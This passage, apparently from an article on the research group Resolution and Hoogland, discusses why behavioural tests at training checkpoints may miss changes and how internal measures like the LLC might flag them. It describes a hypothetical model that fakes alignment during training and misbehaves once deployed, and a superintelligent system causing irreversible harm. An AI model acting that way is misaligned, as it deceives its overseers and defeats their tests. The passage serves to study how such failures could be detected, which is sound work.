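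Detecting a change also requires a test that reveals it, however often a developer saves checkpoints. Hoogland gives the example of a model that pretends to be aligned during training and misbehaves once it is in use. Tests of its behaviour could look normal at every checkpoint. The founders similarly wrote in 2023 that checking a system's inputs and outputs is generally not enough to show that it works as intended. An internal measurement such as the LLC might show that something had changed, but the developer would have to decide whether to stop a costly run without knowing what the change was.

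Resolution's founders describe most alignment methods at AI companies as reactive, meaning that the methods work but give no principled indication of when they will fail. This objection is strong where a single failure could be irreversible. A superintelligent system might do lasting damage during even a short delay, and the developer could not undo it by returning to a checkpoint.
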